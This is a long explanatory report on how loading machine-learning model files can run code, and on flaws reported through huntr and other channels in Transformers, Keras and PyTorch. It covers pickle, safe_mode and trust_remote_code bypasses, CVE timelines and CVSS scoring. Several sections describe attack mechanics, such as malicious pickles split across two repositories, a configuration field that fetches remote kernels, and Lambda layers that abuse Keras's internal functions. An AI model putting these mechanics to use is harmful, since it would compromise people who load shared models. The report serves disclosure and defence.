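# huntr findings in Hugging Face Transformers, Keras and PyTorch

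## Why loading a model can run code, and how huntr handles a report

Huntr is a website where security researchers earn money by finding flaws in AI software. From August 2023 to June 2026 it mainly ran a bug bounty programme for open-source AI projects. A researcher reported a flaw privately, the project's maintainers had time to fix it, and huntr paid the researcher. The projects included three widely used Python libraries. PyTorch does the numerical work of training and running neural networks. Keras gives programmers simpler building blocks for the same job. Transformers, made by Hugging Face, downloads ready-made models from the company's public website and runs them.

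Many of the reports about these libraries describe the same problem in different places. Someone loads a model published by a stranger, expecting a large set of numbers, and loading it runs instructions that the stranger chose. A related group of reports concerns programs that accept work from other machines over a network. The result is usually called arbitrary code execution, meaning that the attacker's instructions run with the permissions of the person or service that loaded the file and can read or delete whatever that person or service could. Huntr was one of several channels for such findings, and some of the best-known flaws in the three libraries became public through others.

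### What a saved model contains

Most of a saved model is weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, but weights alone can't compute anything. *Save, serialize, and export models*, a Keras guide by Kovelamudi and Chollet, lists four parts of a Keras model: the architecture (which layers it has and how they connect), the weights, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training, and the losses and metrics that measure how well training is going. Keras packs all of these into a zip archive, with the architecture in a text file and the weights in a separate binary file. PyTorch also writes a zip archive by default. According to its *Serialization semantics*, the raw numbers are in their own folder, and a file in Python's pickle format describes the objects they belong to.

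Copying numbers into memory is harmless enough. Loading the other parts is riskier, because rebuilding a layer means running the code that builds layers, and something in the file has to indicate which code to run. Rebuilding objects from stored bytes or text is called deserialization.

Pickle stores a Python object as a small program. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this program as a list of instructions for a simple machine inside Python, which keeps its intermediate results on a stack. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack. Others name a Python function or class, which the machine then imports. Another instruction calls the function with arguments from the stack and puts the result back. When the program ends, the item on top of the stack is the loaded object.

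A pickle of `range(15)`, Python's way of writing the whole numbers from 0 to 14, holds the name `range`, the module where Python can find it, and three arguments (start at 0, stop before 15, go up by 1). Loading the pickle calls `range` with those arguments to rebuild the object. A pickle can name any other function on the victim's machine in the same way, including functions that delete files or start other programs, so an attacker doesn't need to hide code in the file. Python's *pickle*, the official manual page for the format, opens with a warning never to load such data from an untrusted source.

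A configuration file describes the object, and the library builds it. In the Keras guide, a programmer writes a layer that multiplies its input by a number named `factor`, then registers the layer's class. This adds the class to what Kovelamudi and Chollet call a master list of classes that Keras recognises. When Keras saves the layer, it writes the registered name and the value of `factor` to the file, but not the code for the multiplication. When Keras loads the file, it looks up the name, finds the programmer's class and builds a layer with that value.

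*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) argues that a text format does not by itself make a model safe to load, and supports this with six previously unknown flaws. Pickle and configuration loaders both turn a name in a file into running code. By default, pickle imports any name it meets. A configuration loader looks the name up, and an attacker can exploit it if the lookup accepts names that the library's developers did not anticipate. A configuration can also carry code itself. For example, a Keras Lambda layer wraps a Python function, which Keras may store inside the model file as bytecode, the compiled form that Python executes.

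Another option is a format that stores no names of code, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers with their labels and shapes, so the loader has nothing to look up or call. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has passed independent security audits. However, it cannot record the model's architecture, which has to come from installed code, a configuration file, or Python files that the publisher supplies with the weights. With the last two, users must again decide whether to trust the source.

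### The trust settings, and what PyTorch's refuses

Each library has a setting whose purpose is to stop a file from running code unless the user agrees. In Transformers, `trust_remote_code` decides whether the library may run Python files that come with a downloaded model, and it is off by default. In Keras, `safe_mode` blocks the loading of Lambda layers that contain stored code, and it is on by default. In PyTorch, `weights_only` limits what a pickle file may call, and has been the default since version 2.6. (The names pull in opposite directions: turning on the first removes a protection, turning on either of the others adds one.)

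PyTorch kept pickle and tried to make it safer with a setting that restricts the loader. An ordinary pickle loader imports any function that the file names. The restricted loader looks up each name in a table and stops with an error if the name is missing. According to the comments in PyTorch's *weights only unpickler*, the source file for this loader, the table holds PyTorch's own array types, the functions that reassemble arrays, and two standard Python containers. The loader may not import anything new while it runs. A user whose model needs another function can add it to the table or turn the setting off. The error message gives both options, on condition that the user trusts the source.

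According to PyTorch, the setting "does not guard against denial of service attacks", in which a file crashes the machine or exhausts its resources, and a malicious file might still corrupt memory.

With a short table, the restricted loader also refuses legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle (a repository is the folder of files for one project) and inspected which functions each file names, without running any of them. Seventy-four repositories would not download or could not be analysed. Of the remaining 1,426 repositories, 219 (15.4%) held at least one model that the loader refuses under its default table. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in March 2025, the last month of the study. Only 36 functions caused all the refusals, and many of them came from ordinary libraries such as Transformers and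 NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays.

Flair, a library for analysing text, needs functions outside the table, so its loading code turns the restricted loader off. Someone who loads Flair's model for spotting names in English text, which has had over a million downloads, is never asked whether to turn it off. An administrator can set an environment variable that overrides such code and forces restricted loading everywhere, but then models that need those functions fail to load.

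Pickle is also still widely used. In the same month, about 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files. Repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion. Because the second figure counts downloads per repository, we can't tell from it which of the two files people loaded.

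PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, replaces PyTorch's single table with a separate one for each library. It reads the library's source code in advance, starts from the class of model that the user expects, and works out which classes and functions a genuine file could need. It produces a list of names that the file may import, which had 767 to 1,816 entries in their tests, and a list of functions that the file may call, which had 61 to 64. If a file imports an unlisted name, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something later tries to use it.

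PickleBall's evaluation used 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. PickleBall loaded and correctly ran 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), against 157 (62.3%) for PyTorch's restricted loader, and both blocked all 84 malicious files. Two scanners, which search models for known signs of danger, missed 9 and 40 of the 84. The gain over PyTorch comes entirely from 95 models in four libraries, including Flair. PickleBall accepted 46 of them, and PyTorch's loader accepted none. PickleBall did slightly worse on the other twelve libraries, failing on two models that PyTorch's loader accepted.

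The perfect score against malicious files deserves some caution. Scanners had already found nearly all of the 84 files on Hugging Face, and these files call functions that models don't need. An attacker who could do harm using only permitted functions would get past this kind of defence. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack, and leave open whether one is possible. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis could process it.

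### From a private report to a CVE

A researcher who found a way past one of these checks could report it to huntr. Under huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, as they stood in September 2025, the researcher filled in a form, and at first only the researcher, the project's maintainers and huntr's staff could see the report. Huntr invited the maintainers to confirm or reject it. If they did not answer, huntr's team decided within 45 days.

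Once a report was confirmed, the researcher received a bounty and, where applicable, a CVE. A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability, which lets security notices, software updates and news stories refer to the same flaw. Huntr became one of the bodies authorised to assign CVEs, and DEVOPSdigest's *Protect AI Acquires huntr and Launches Bug Bounty Platform* (2023) reports that it was the fifth-largest in the world in 2022. Huntr promised to generally respect a maintainer's wishes, but reserved the right to overrule a maintainer who did not want a CVE if the flaw put many users at serious risk.

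Maintainers then usually fixed the flaw themselves and told huntr which code change contained the fix, though the researcher could also propose one. Whoever fixed the flaw earned a second bounty. The report and any CVE were scheduled for publication 90 days after the report was created, unless the maintainers asked for more time.

Huntr closed many reports as "informative", meaning that it did not treat them as valid vulnerabilities. When maintainers took no part in the review, huntr gave this label to reports without a clear real-world effect. Its guidelines list kinds of report that would probably receive the label, including most complaints that a library on the user's own machine loads pickle files.

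Huntr's *huggingface / transformers* page shows how often this happened. In May 2026, none of the 51 reports at the top of its list, dated mid-March to mid-May, counted as valid. Of these, 22 were marked informative, 19 duplicate and 10 "self closed". The list probably understates the share of valid reports, because a valid report from those weeks would normally still have been inside its 90-day private period.

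The title of one of those duplicates is only a severity rating in a system called CVSS, made up of eight coded entries and the resulting score of 8.6, which counts as high. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10, and a formula computes them from how an attack works and what it damages. These entries describe an attack over a network (AV:N) that needs no special conditions (AC:L), no account (PR:N) and no action by the victim (UI:N). The attack reaches beyond the flawed component (S:C) and exposes confidential data (C:H), but it doesn't alter data (I:N) or interrupt the service (A:N). The first four entries yield about 3.9 points for ease of attack, and the damage yields about 4.0. Because of the S:C entry, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08, then rounds up to 8.6. Choosing the entries is a matter of judgement, and this report was rejected despite its high score.

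Huntr paid researchers according to the severity of the flaw. In May 2026 it offered $1,500 for a critical flaw in Transformers, $750 for a high one, $125 for a medium one and $20 for a low one. It had a separate programme for model file vulnerabilities, its term for flaws that a malicious model file triggers when someone loads it. In March 2026 huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* page listed rewards of up to $3,000, or up to $1,500 if the format was pickle. Huntr also warned there that it could not confirm CVEs or disclosure dates for these reports, even though they could earn the most.

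### Who owns huntr, and what it still accepts

Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 as huntr.dev, a platform for all open-source software. Protect AI, which sells security products for AI systems, bought it in August 2023 and narrowed it to AI. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, completed its purchase of Protect AI, including huntr, on 22 July 2025 (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). Under huntr's *Participation Terms* of June 2026, researchers now contract directly with Palo Alto Networks.

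Huntr stopped accepting new reports about libraries on 30 June 2026. It announced the change that month in *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, and replaced the programme with timed contests in which participants attack AI agents that huntr has set up. On 31 July it froze the remaining library reports and said that any still unprocessed would stay private and earn nothing. It advised maintainers to move to other channels, such as GitHub's security advisories.

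Huntr gave the burden of sorting reports as its reason, and its complaints included duplicates and arguments over CVSS scores. It did not blame AI-written reports, but Google did when it froze part of its own open-source bounty programme a few months later (Arntz, 2026, *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*).

Huntr's model file programme continued after the library programme ended. In June, huntr promised ample notice before any change to the model file programme and a decision on every pending report. By August, it had removed both promises from the same page and said only that the programme remained open while it watched how the contests went. The new terms also forbid researchers from disclosing their submissions to any third party, and have no equivalent of the old rule of publication after 90 days.

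## Hugging Face Transformers: code that ran without the user's consent

Most people use Transformers through one function, `from_pretrained()`, which loads a model from a named repository on the Hugging Face Hub, the company's model website. The `trust_remote_code` setting protects them only if the library checks it before running a repository's code. In *How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*, a 2024 talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, Peng Zhou described two flaws from 2023 that let a repository run code without that check.

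### Two kinds of file that loaded automatically

Zhou, an associate professor at Shanghai University, read the code of 33 libraries that work with the Hub and counted 58 unsafe calls to Python's pickle loader. An attacker could reach six of them when people used the libraries as Hugging Face's pages described. Three of the six were in Transformers. Zhou reported them through huntr, which assigned two CVEs.

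CVE-2023-6730 is a vulnerability in `RagRetriever`, which finds passages in a collection of documents for a language model to use in its answers. The model's configuration file gives the location of the collection's index, which can be in a different repository on the Hub. `RagRetriever.from_pretrained()` downloaded pickle files from that location and loaded them. An attacker therefore needed one repository to attract victims and another to hold the malicious pickles, as Protect AI's *RCE and Worm Infection via Deserialization in RagRetriever Model Loading* (2023) explains.

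A careful user could have inspected the first repository and still been attacked. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the Hub shows which functions each pickle file would import, so that people can check a file before loading it. In this attack, the Hub would have shown nothing suspicious in the first repository. The dangerous files were in the second one, which the user had not chosen and had no reason to visit.

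CVE-2023-7018 concerns the tokenizer for Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019. A tokenizer splits text into pieces and converts each piece to a number, using a vocabulary that comes with the model. Transformer-XL's vocabulary was a pickle file, which `TransfoXLTokenizer` loaded automatically. A vocabulary can be stored as plain text, so users had little reason to expect that loading one could run code.

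Here too the attacker could split the attack between two repositories. Protect AI's *Remote Code Execution via Malicious Model* (2023) describes a vocabulary file that the Hub's scanner does not flag but that causes a second file to load from elsewhere. Rechecking the first repository gave the user too little information, because the scanner examined files one at a time and flagged only functions already known to be dangerous.

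Leaving `trust_remote_code` off did not protect users, because that setting covered Python files and these were pickles. PyTorch's restricted loader, which had existed since October 2022, did not help either, because Transformers opened these files with Python's ordinary pickle loader.

Huntr initially closed Zhou's report as informative, according to its *Navigating AI/ML Bug Bounty Hunting*, which adds that loading a local pickle file is not considered a serious vulnerability in many AI libraries. Huntr changed its decision after Zhou showed that an attacker could supply the file remotely, through a normal call to `from_pretrained()`. The pickle loader was equally dangerous in both versions of the report, but the second showed how a stranger's file could reach it without the victim deciding to open a pickle.

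### What the worm needed

The title of Zhou's talk refers to a worm because the malicious code, once running, could upload a copy of the attacker's repository to the victim's own Hugging Face account. The copy would appear under the name of the victim, whom other users might know. Anyone who loaded it would run the same code and might spread it further.

Protect AI notes that the RagRetriever attack could spread only if the victim had write permission on the Hub. In practice, the malicious code needed a login on the victim's machine that allowed uploads. Each new infection also required another person to load an infected repository, whereas some network worms move between machines unaided. An attacker would have had to persuade at least the first victims to load the model.

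Zhou showed that the copying worked between test accounts, and reported no infections outside those tests. How far the copying would have spread is guesswork, because that depends on how many people load models from accounts they don't know while logged in with upload rights.

### The fix in version 4.36

Hugging Face fixed both flaws with a single commit, released in version 4.36 in December 2023. SentinelOne's *CVE-2023-6730* reproduces part of the commit. The new code reads `TRUST_REMOTE_CODE`, an environment variable (a named piece of text that a program can look up while it runs), and converts the text to true or false. The retriever and the tokenizer call the pickle loader only if the result is true.

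The release notes, *pypi transformers 4.36.0*, list this as a breaking change, meaning some programs that used to work would stop working until their owners opted in. They also record that Hugging Face decided to deprecate Transformer-XL. The model's current manual page, *Transformer XL*, gives the pickle problem as the reason and recommends newer models.

The environment variable has almost the same name as the `trust_remote_code` argument, but it applies to the whole running program, while a programmer passes the argument in one call, for one model. Someone who sets the variable to load one trusted vocabulary therefore also permits pickle loading from any later repository that uses either component.

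Opting in also restores the full danger of pickle, because the new check, unlike PyTorch's restricted loader, has no list of permitted functions. Hugging Face advises people who need Transformer-XL to request a specific revision of the repository. This protects them if someone later replaces a safe file with a malicious one, but not if the file was already malicious in that revision. A revision also applies to only one repository, so fixing the revision of the first repository in the RagRetriever attack would not have frozen the contents of the second.

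The fix leaves the decision to the user. Zhou doubted that users could handle it, and asked whether every AI scientist could be expected to become a security expert. The talk's advice was to open downloaded models only in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine. Zhou wanted Hugging Face to stop automatic downloads of pickle files that its scanner had flagged, and library maintainers to avoid pickle or restrict what it could import.

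### How one flaw scored both 9.6 and 7.8

Huntr gave CVE-2023-7018 a CVSS score of 9.6 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.8 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2023-7018* (2023) lists both assessments. Six of the eight ratings are the same in both: the attack needs no special conditions (AC:L) and no account (PR:N), the victim must do something (UI:R), and the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high (an H for each). For the other two, huntr treated the attack as coming over a network (AV:N) with changed scope (S:C), and NVD treated it as local (AV:L) with unchanged scope (S:U).

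CVSS version 3.1 assigns a number to each entry and scores ease of attack by multiplying 8.22 by the numbers for the first four entries. A network attack has the value 0.85, so huntr's entries give 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84. Replacing the first 0.85 with 0.55, the value for a local attack, gives 1.83.

For damage, each H counts as 0.56, and the three combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915. If the scope is unchanged, the formula multiplies this by 6.42 and gets 5.87. If the scope is changed, it uses 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵, which comes to 6.05. The score is the sum of ease and damage, with an extra multiplication by 1.08 for changed scope, rounded up to one decimal place. (Huntr used version 3.0 of CVSS, which gives the same result here.)

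| | Network, changed scope (huntr) | Network, unchanged scope | Local, unchanged scope (NVD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of attack | 2.84 | 2.84 | 1.83 |
| Damage | 6.05 | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Sum | 8.88 | 8.71 | 7.71 |
| After the scope multiplier | 9.59 | 8.71 | 7.71 |
| Score | 9.6 | 8.8 | 7.8 |

So choosing between network and local changes the score by 1.0 point, and the choice about scope changes it by 0.8. Assessors have also used the combination in the middle column. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-14921* shows it for a later Transformer-XL report. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Transformers Transformer-XL Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution* (2025) published that report a year after the vendor had rejected it through a bounty programme that the notice doesn't name.

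NVD seems to have the better case on scope. A Python library runs with the user's permissions, and so does any code it loads. The worm did reach the victim's Hub account, but it used access that the victim's machine already had. It is harder to decide whether the attack counts as local. CVSS treats an attack as local when the victim has to open a malicious document, even one from the internet. But with `from_pretrained()`, the library does the downloading, and the victim may never see a file.

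NVD did not apply its own interpretation consistently. It scored CVE-2023-6730, which the same commit fixed, at 8.8, treating it as a network attack that needs no action by the victim (GCVE's *CVE-2023-6730* (2023)), although somebody has to load the model there too. Huntr scored that flaw at 9.0 and did treat an action by the victim as necessary.

### A configuration field that fetched code in 2026

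The 4.36 fix dealt with two components that loaded pickles. In February 2026 the company Pluto Security reported to huntr that a plain text configuration file could make Transformers run a stranger's Python code with `trust_remote_code` off and without loading a pickle. Huntr eventually assigned the flaw CVE-2026-4372.

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces the flaw to a feature meant to make models run faster. Since March 2025, Transformers has been able to download kernels from the Hub. Kernels are small programs that speed up attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate the words of its input to one another. They come as Python packages, and importing one runs code inside it.

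When Transformers read a model's configuration file, it set a few known fields and then copied all the others into its own configuration object. It accepted a field meant for internal use that selected the attention implementation. If the field's value looked like the name of a Hub repository, the kernel loader downloaded and imported that repository without checking `trust_remote_code`.

The developers had protected nearby parts of the code. Transformers deleted the internal field when it saved a configuration. When it read one, it replaced the public version of the same option with the caller's choice but did not filter the internal field. An attacker's value could enter only during reading.

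Since version 5.3.0, the library ignores that internal field and a similar one when it reads a configuration file. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for kernels from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones protects only against fields somebody has thought of.

Pluto Security reports that the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional `kernels` package installed. This range is more credible than the one in the CVE record, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), which covers all versions before 5.3.0. Pluto Security identifies the change that created the vulnerable route, which Hugging Face released in 4.56.0 on 29 August 2025, whereas OSV lists the introducing commit as unknown and includes every version back to 0.1.2. The CVE record is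 certainly too broad, because Transformers could not load kernels before 4.50.0. Security tools that rely on the record will flag old installations that don't have this flaw, though many of them have other flaws.

The extra condition also limits the number of people exposed. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions during the 27 weeks before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. The second figure is the better guide because the attack needed both packages. Neither is a count of people, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly and one download can end up on many machines.

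Huntr's automated triage wrongly closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated 2024 submission, so Pluto Security had to contact Hugging Face through a private GitHub advisory. Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March, nine days after the first report, and then asked huntr to reopen the case. The CVE appeared on 24 May. In the 81 days between the fix and the CVE, the only public notice was an item in the release notes that mentioned a security vulnerability among other kernel repairs, without giving its severity or explaining what an attacker could do.

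Pluto Security and Hugging Face also disagreed about severity. Pluto Security proposed a score of 9.6, and Hugging Face reduced it to 7.8 by treating the attack as local with unchanged scope, as NVD had done for Zhou's tokenizer flaw. Another flaw from the same months kept its score of 9.6. It affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026), Transformers read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration file and used it instead of the user's when loading another model inside LightGlue. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241 python-transformers* (2026) identifies this flaw as CVE-2026-5241, and it is unclear whether it came through huntr. It's hard to see why the two scores should differ by 1.8 points, since in both cases loading a stranger's model ran the stranger's code after the user had refused permission.

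### Code on disk before the question

CVE-2026-80047 is a milder failure, in which the check for consent came too late. A model repository can include its own Python code for generating text, which the function `load_custom_generate()` fetches. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 this function downloaded the file and saved it in a local cache before checking `trust_remote_code`. The code did not run unless the user agreed, but if the user refused, the file stayed on the disk. Other loading functions in Transformers check before downloading.

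CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that in environments that reuse the cache, a later load that the user does trust might run the leftover file. It describes no working attack, and until someone shows one, this is a much smaller problem than CVE-2026-4372.

The same function also required consent to run code from the Hub, but not code in a folder on the user's own machine, which it treated as trusted. Hugging Face fixed this in 2026 with a commit shown in SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*. A local folder may well be a copy of something a stranger published, and `from_pretrained()` already required consent for model code stored that way.

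Prasanna Dabi reported CVE-2026-80047, and CERT/CC, not huntr, made it public. CERT/CC notified Hugging Face on 4 August 2026. When it published its note on 1 September, it had received no statement from the company and knew of no patch. It advised users not to use the function with untrusted repositories and to clear unexpected files from the cache.

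## Keras: Lambda layers and the limits of safe mode

A Transformers model that needs its own code usually keeps it in separate Python files, but a Keras model can carry code inside the model file, in a Lambda layer. The layer lets a programmer add a simple operation, such as halving every number that passes through the network, by writing a one-line function instead of defining a new class. When loading a model, Keras versions before 2.13 rebuilt this function from the bytecode in the file and ran it, regardless of who had written it.

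This danger became public in April 2024 as CVE-2024-3660, when CERT/CC, which also published the Transformers cache flaw, released *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024). It did not come through huntr. Keras can run its calculations on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, whose security policy equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. Google therefore considered the Lambda problem documented behaviour, not a vulnerability. CERT/CC published a CVE anyway, to give users a reason to upgrade to version 2.13, which already blocked such layers by default. Tenable's *CVE-2024-3660* (2024) lists a severity score of 9.8.

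### What safe mode checks

The protection in version 2.13 was `safe_mode`. When Keras rebuilds a Lambda layer, it checks for a label that marks the function as stored bytecode. If it finds the label and safe mode is on, it stops with an error. *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025), by the security company JFrog, reproduces the code for this check, which is only a few lines long.

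But a Lambda layer can also name a function already installed on the victim's machine. Such an entry contains no bytecode and has no label, so it passes the test. TensorFlow's *load model* manual page described the setting as disallowing only "unsafe lambda deserialization", and only in the newest file format.

Safe mode doesn't cover weight files either. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists a flaw in which a weight file points to another file on the victim's disk. Keras copied the contents of that file into the model, where they could leak through its outputs or a re-saved copy. Keras' manual page *Serialization utilities* now states more cautiously that safe mode is for code stored in the model file and "does not provide isolation from the local Python environment".

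### A configuration that could name any module

In a Keras configuration, the entry for each layer gives a class name and the Python module that contains it. Before version 3.9, Keras imported that module without checking that it belonged to Keras, then looked up the name there. If it found an ordinary function instead of a layer, it accepted the function without further checks.

Keras reconnects a model's layers by calling each one on the inputs listed in the configuration. An attacker could put a function in a layer's place, and Keras would call it with arguments of the attacker's choice. The file needed no bytecode, so safe mode did not reject it.

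Gabriele Digregorio of Politecnico di Milano reported the flaw to Google, which assigned CVE-2025-1550. The CVE record, reproduced in GCVE's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025), lists only versions before 3.8.0 as affected. The Keras team's advisory, which GCVE carries under the same title, gives 3.9.0 as the first fixed version. The advisory is right, because the 3.8.0 source code printed in Huntr's *Hunting Vulnerabilities in Keras Model Deserialization* still contains the unrestricted import. A security tool that relies on the CVE record will wrongly treat 3.8.0 as safe.

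According to huntr, its researcher Mevlüt Akçam found the flaw before Google filed the CVE, which huntr describes as an independent report of the same problem. In *Inside CVE-2025-1550*, Akçam describes finding it while looking for a target for huntr's model file bounties, and adds that an attacker could use only the model file's configuration. Neither article dates Akçam's discovery, and the CVE record credits only Digregorio. The two may well have found the same missing check independently.

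Digregorio and colleagues searched for earlier flaws and found that huntr appears to have rejected at least one Keras report that led to a change. In February 2024 a researcher told huntr that a malicious Keras model could run code, because Keras allowed pickle data when it read weights from `.npz` files, a rarely used NumPy format. Keras disallowed pickle in those files in January 2025, without an advisory or a CVE.

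### The package list and the functions inside it

Keras 3.9 let a configuration import only from the packages `keras`, `keras_hub`, `keras_cv` and `keras_nlp`, though programmers could still register their own classes.

This rule permits only listed items, whereas safe mode forbids one known danger and so has the weakness that Pluto Security saw in lists of forbidden fields. A list of permitted items blocks anything nobody considered, but it fails if something on the list is dangerous. The Keras list permitted whole packages, including `keras`, which contains layers but also functions that download files, change settings and load other models.

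JFrog published a way round the list on 12 March 2025, eight days after the release of 3.9. It used a Lambda layer that named Keras's own function for downloading files. A Lambda layer always passes the model's data as the first argument, which rules out many functions, but the model file can set the other arguments by name. In this case, those arguments set what to download and where to save it. OSV's advisory, *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025), describes the direct result as overwriting files, which in many cases leads to arbitrary code execution. For example, an attacker could replace the list of keys accepted for logging in to the machine.

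The flaw was assigned CVE-2025-8747 and credited to Andrey Polkovnichenko of JFrog. Peng Zhou, who had found the 2023 pickle flaws in Transformers, discovered it independently. According to JFrog, both reported it to Keras, so it did not come through huntr either.

The Milan researchers found a more direct way around safe mode and reported it to Google. Their model file called the Keras function that turns safe mode off, then loaded stored code as usual. Google gave this a separate identifier, CVE-2025-9906.

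Keras fixed both flaws in version 3.11.0. Anything a configuration imports must now belong to the base class that Keras uses for the saveable parts of a model, so a configuration can no longer import ordinary functions. Keras also blocked several of its internal functions by name. According to GitLab, a configuration can no longer change the safe mode setting. Polkovnichenko had also proposed an option to refuse every Lambda layer, and another to let users list the functions such a layer may call. The second would have permitted individual functions, as PyTorch's restricted loader does, instead of whole packages.

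### The old format that ignored the setting

Keras still reads `.h5` files, the format it used before `.keras`. When a user loaded one with `safe_mode=True`, Keras accepted the setting without a warning but didn't pass it to the older routine that loaded the file. An attacker only needed an `.h5` file with malicious code in an ordinary Lambda layer.

The CERT Coordination Center had already pointed out in April 2024 that Keras did not check older formats. The problem received its own identifier, CVE-2025-9905, 17 months later, after another report by the Milan team. In *The Keras Model.load_model method silently ignores safe_mode=True* (OSV, 2025), the reporter concedes that Keras was behaving as documented but argues that the behaviour misled users. The reporter had asked several colleagues, all security researchers, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

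Google's security team closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" and that its view had changed while handling their previous report. It also said that it was not speaking for the Keras team.

The Keras team saw it differently. It had not answered an email sent to the address in its security policy, but it responded to a private advisory on GitHub and fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3. The reporter had asked for an error message when someone combined safe mode with an `.h5` file. Keras went further and applied the Lambda restrictions to the old format, so harmless `.h5` models still load in safe mode.

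### Two flaws that came through huntr

CVE-2026-1462 concerns `TFSMLayer`, which lets a Keras model include a TensorFlow SavedModel. A SavedModel is a computation stored in TensorFlow's format, and it can run code by design. The layer's configuration holds the path to the SavedModel, which is stored outside the Keras file. Keras loaded the SavedModel at that path without checking `safe_mode`. The restrictions from 2025 did not block this because `TFSMLayer` is a Keras layer from a permitted package.

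In this case the attacker's code ran only during inference, when the victim used the loaded model to make a prediction, according to OSV's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026). A researcher with the username 0xmanan reported the flaw to huntr on 6 January 2026, according to the vulnerability database Vulners. Huntr paid $900 and published the CVE on 13 April. Keras fixed the flaw in version 3.13.2. In the release notes, it thanked 0xmanan and explained that the library now refuses the layer unless the user turns safe mode off.

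In CVE-2026-12481, the function that should have blocked a Lambda layer treated an unset `safe_mode` as false, so it allowed the stored code to run although nobody had agreed to it. Ordinary model loading turns safe mode on for the whole process, but rebuilding a single layer from its configuration or copying an existing model left the value unset. The documentation is also unclear about the default. For one of the functions that rebuild objects, it shows `safe_mode=True` in the function's definition and "defaults to False" in the explanation below.

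Huntr assigned this CVE and published it on 3 July 2026, according to MITRE's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in keras-team/keras* (2026). Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists 3.15.0 as the first version without the flaw. Intruder, a security company that republishes vulnerability records, lists both huntr's score of 8.8 and a score of 9.8 that assumes the attack needs no action by the victim. The higher score suits a service that automatically rebuilds layers from strangers' configurations. People who loaded downloaded models in the normal way were not exposed.

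Version 3.15.0 had the same kind of mistake in `TorchModuleWrapper`, a layer that holds a PyTorch model. The layer could load unrestricted pickle data when a program rebuilt it outside the normal loading process. GitLab lists this flaw but doesn't say how it was reported. It also lists an earlier flaw from 2025, in which the same layer ran code during normal loading despite safe mode.

Researchers kept reporting the original Lambda problem to huntr. In May 2026, seven of the reports at the top of huntr's *keras-team / keras* page had "Lambda" in their titles. Huntr had closed five as duplicates and one as spam. The seventh, labelled "self closed", described code running when the user sets `safe_mode=False`, which the manual warns about.

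### Restricting the format instead

Digregorio and colleagues compared how five popular frameworks save models: Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn (a library for more traditional machine learning) and XGBoost (which builds models out of decision trees). The table gives each framework's main options.

| Format or setting | What the file restores | What limits the code it can run |
|---|---|---|
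| Keras, safe mode on | Whole model | Block on stored Lambda code; custom classes need registration |
| Keras, weights only | Weights | Model code comes separately |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Whole model | Nothing |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | Whole model | Nothing |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | Weights | Restricted pickle loader; model code comes separately |
| scikit-learn with pickle | Whole model | Nothing |
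| scikit-learn with Skops | Whole model | List of trusted types; the user reviews the rest |
| scikit-learn with ONNX | Model for making predictions | Fixed set of operations |
| XGBoost with JSON | Model without some training settings | No executable code in the file |

Like safetensors, the weights-only options require the model's code to come from elsewhere. ONNX, a format shared by many frameworks, permits only a limited set of predefined operations, which makes arbitrary code execution unlikely. However, many scikit-learn models don't fit the format, and it is a poor choice for further training. XGBoost models are easier to store safely because they all have the same basic structure.

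Keras safe mode and Skops, a Hugging Face tool, are both presented as secure ways to restore almost any model from a text description. The researchers read the source code of both by hand and found six flaws, three in each. The Keras flaws were the unrestricted import, the misuse of internal functions and the ignored setting for `.h5` files.

In two of the Skops flaws, the check and the loader used different information. Skops asks users to approve unfamiliar types before it loads a file. In CVE-2025-54413, it showed users the file's declared type but not which part of the object the file would access. In CVE-2025-54412, it checked a name made from two fields, then used only one of them to choose a function. A user could therefore approve something harmless and load something else. Skops 0.12.0 fixed both flaws by making the check and the loader use the same information and showing users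 the missing detail.

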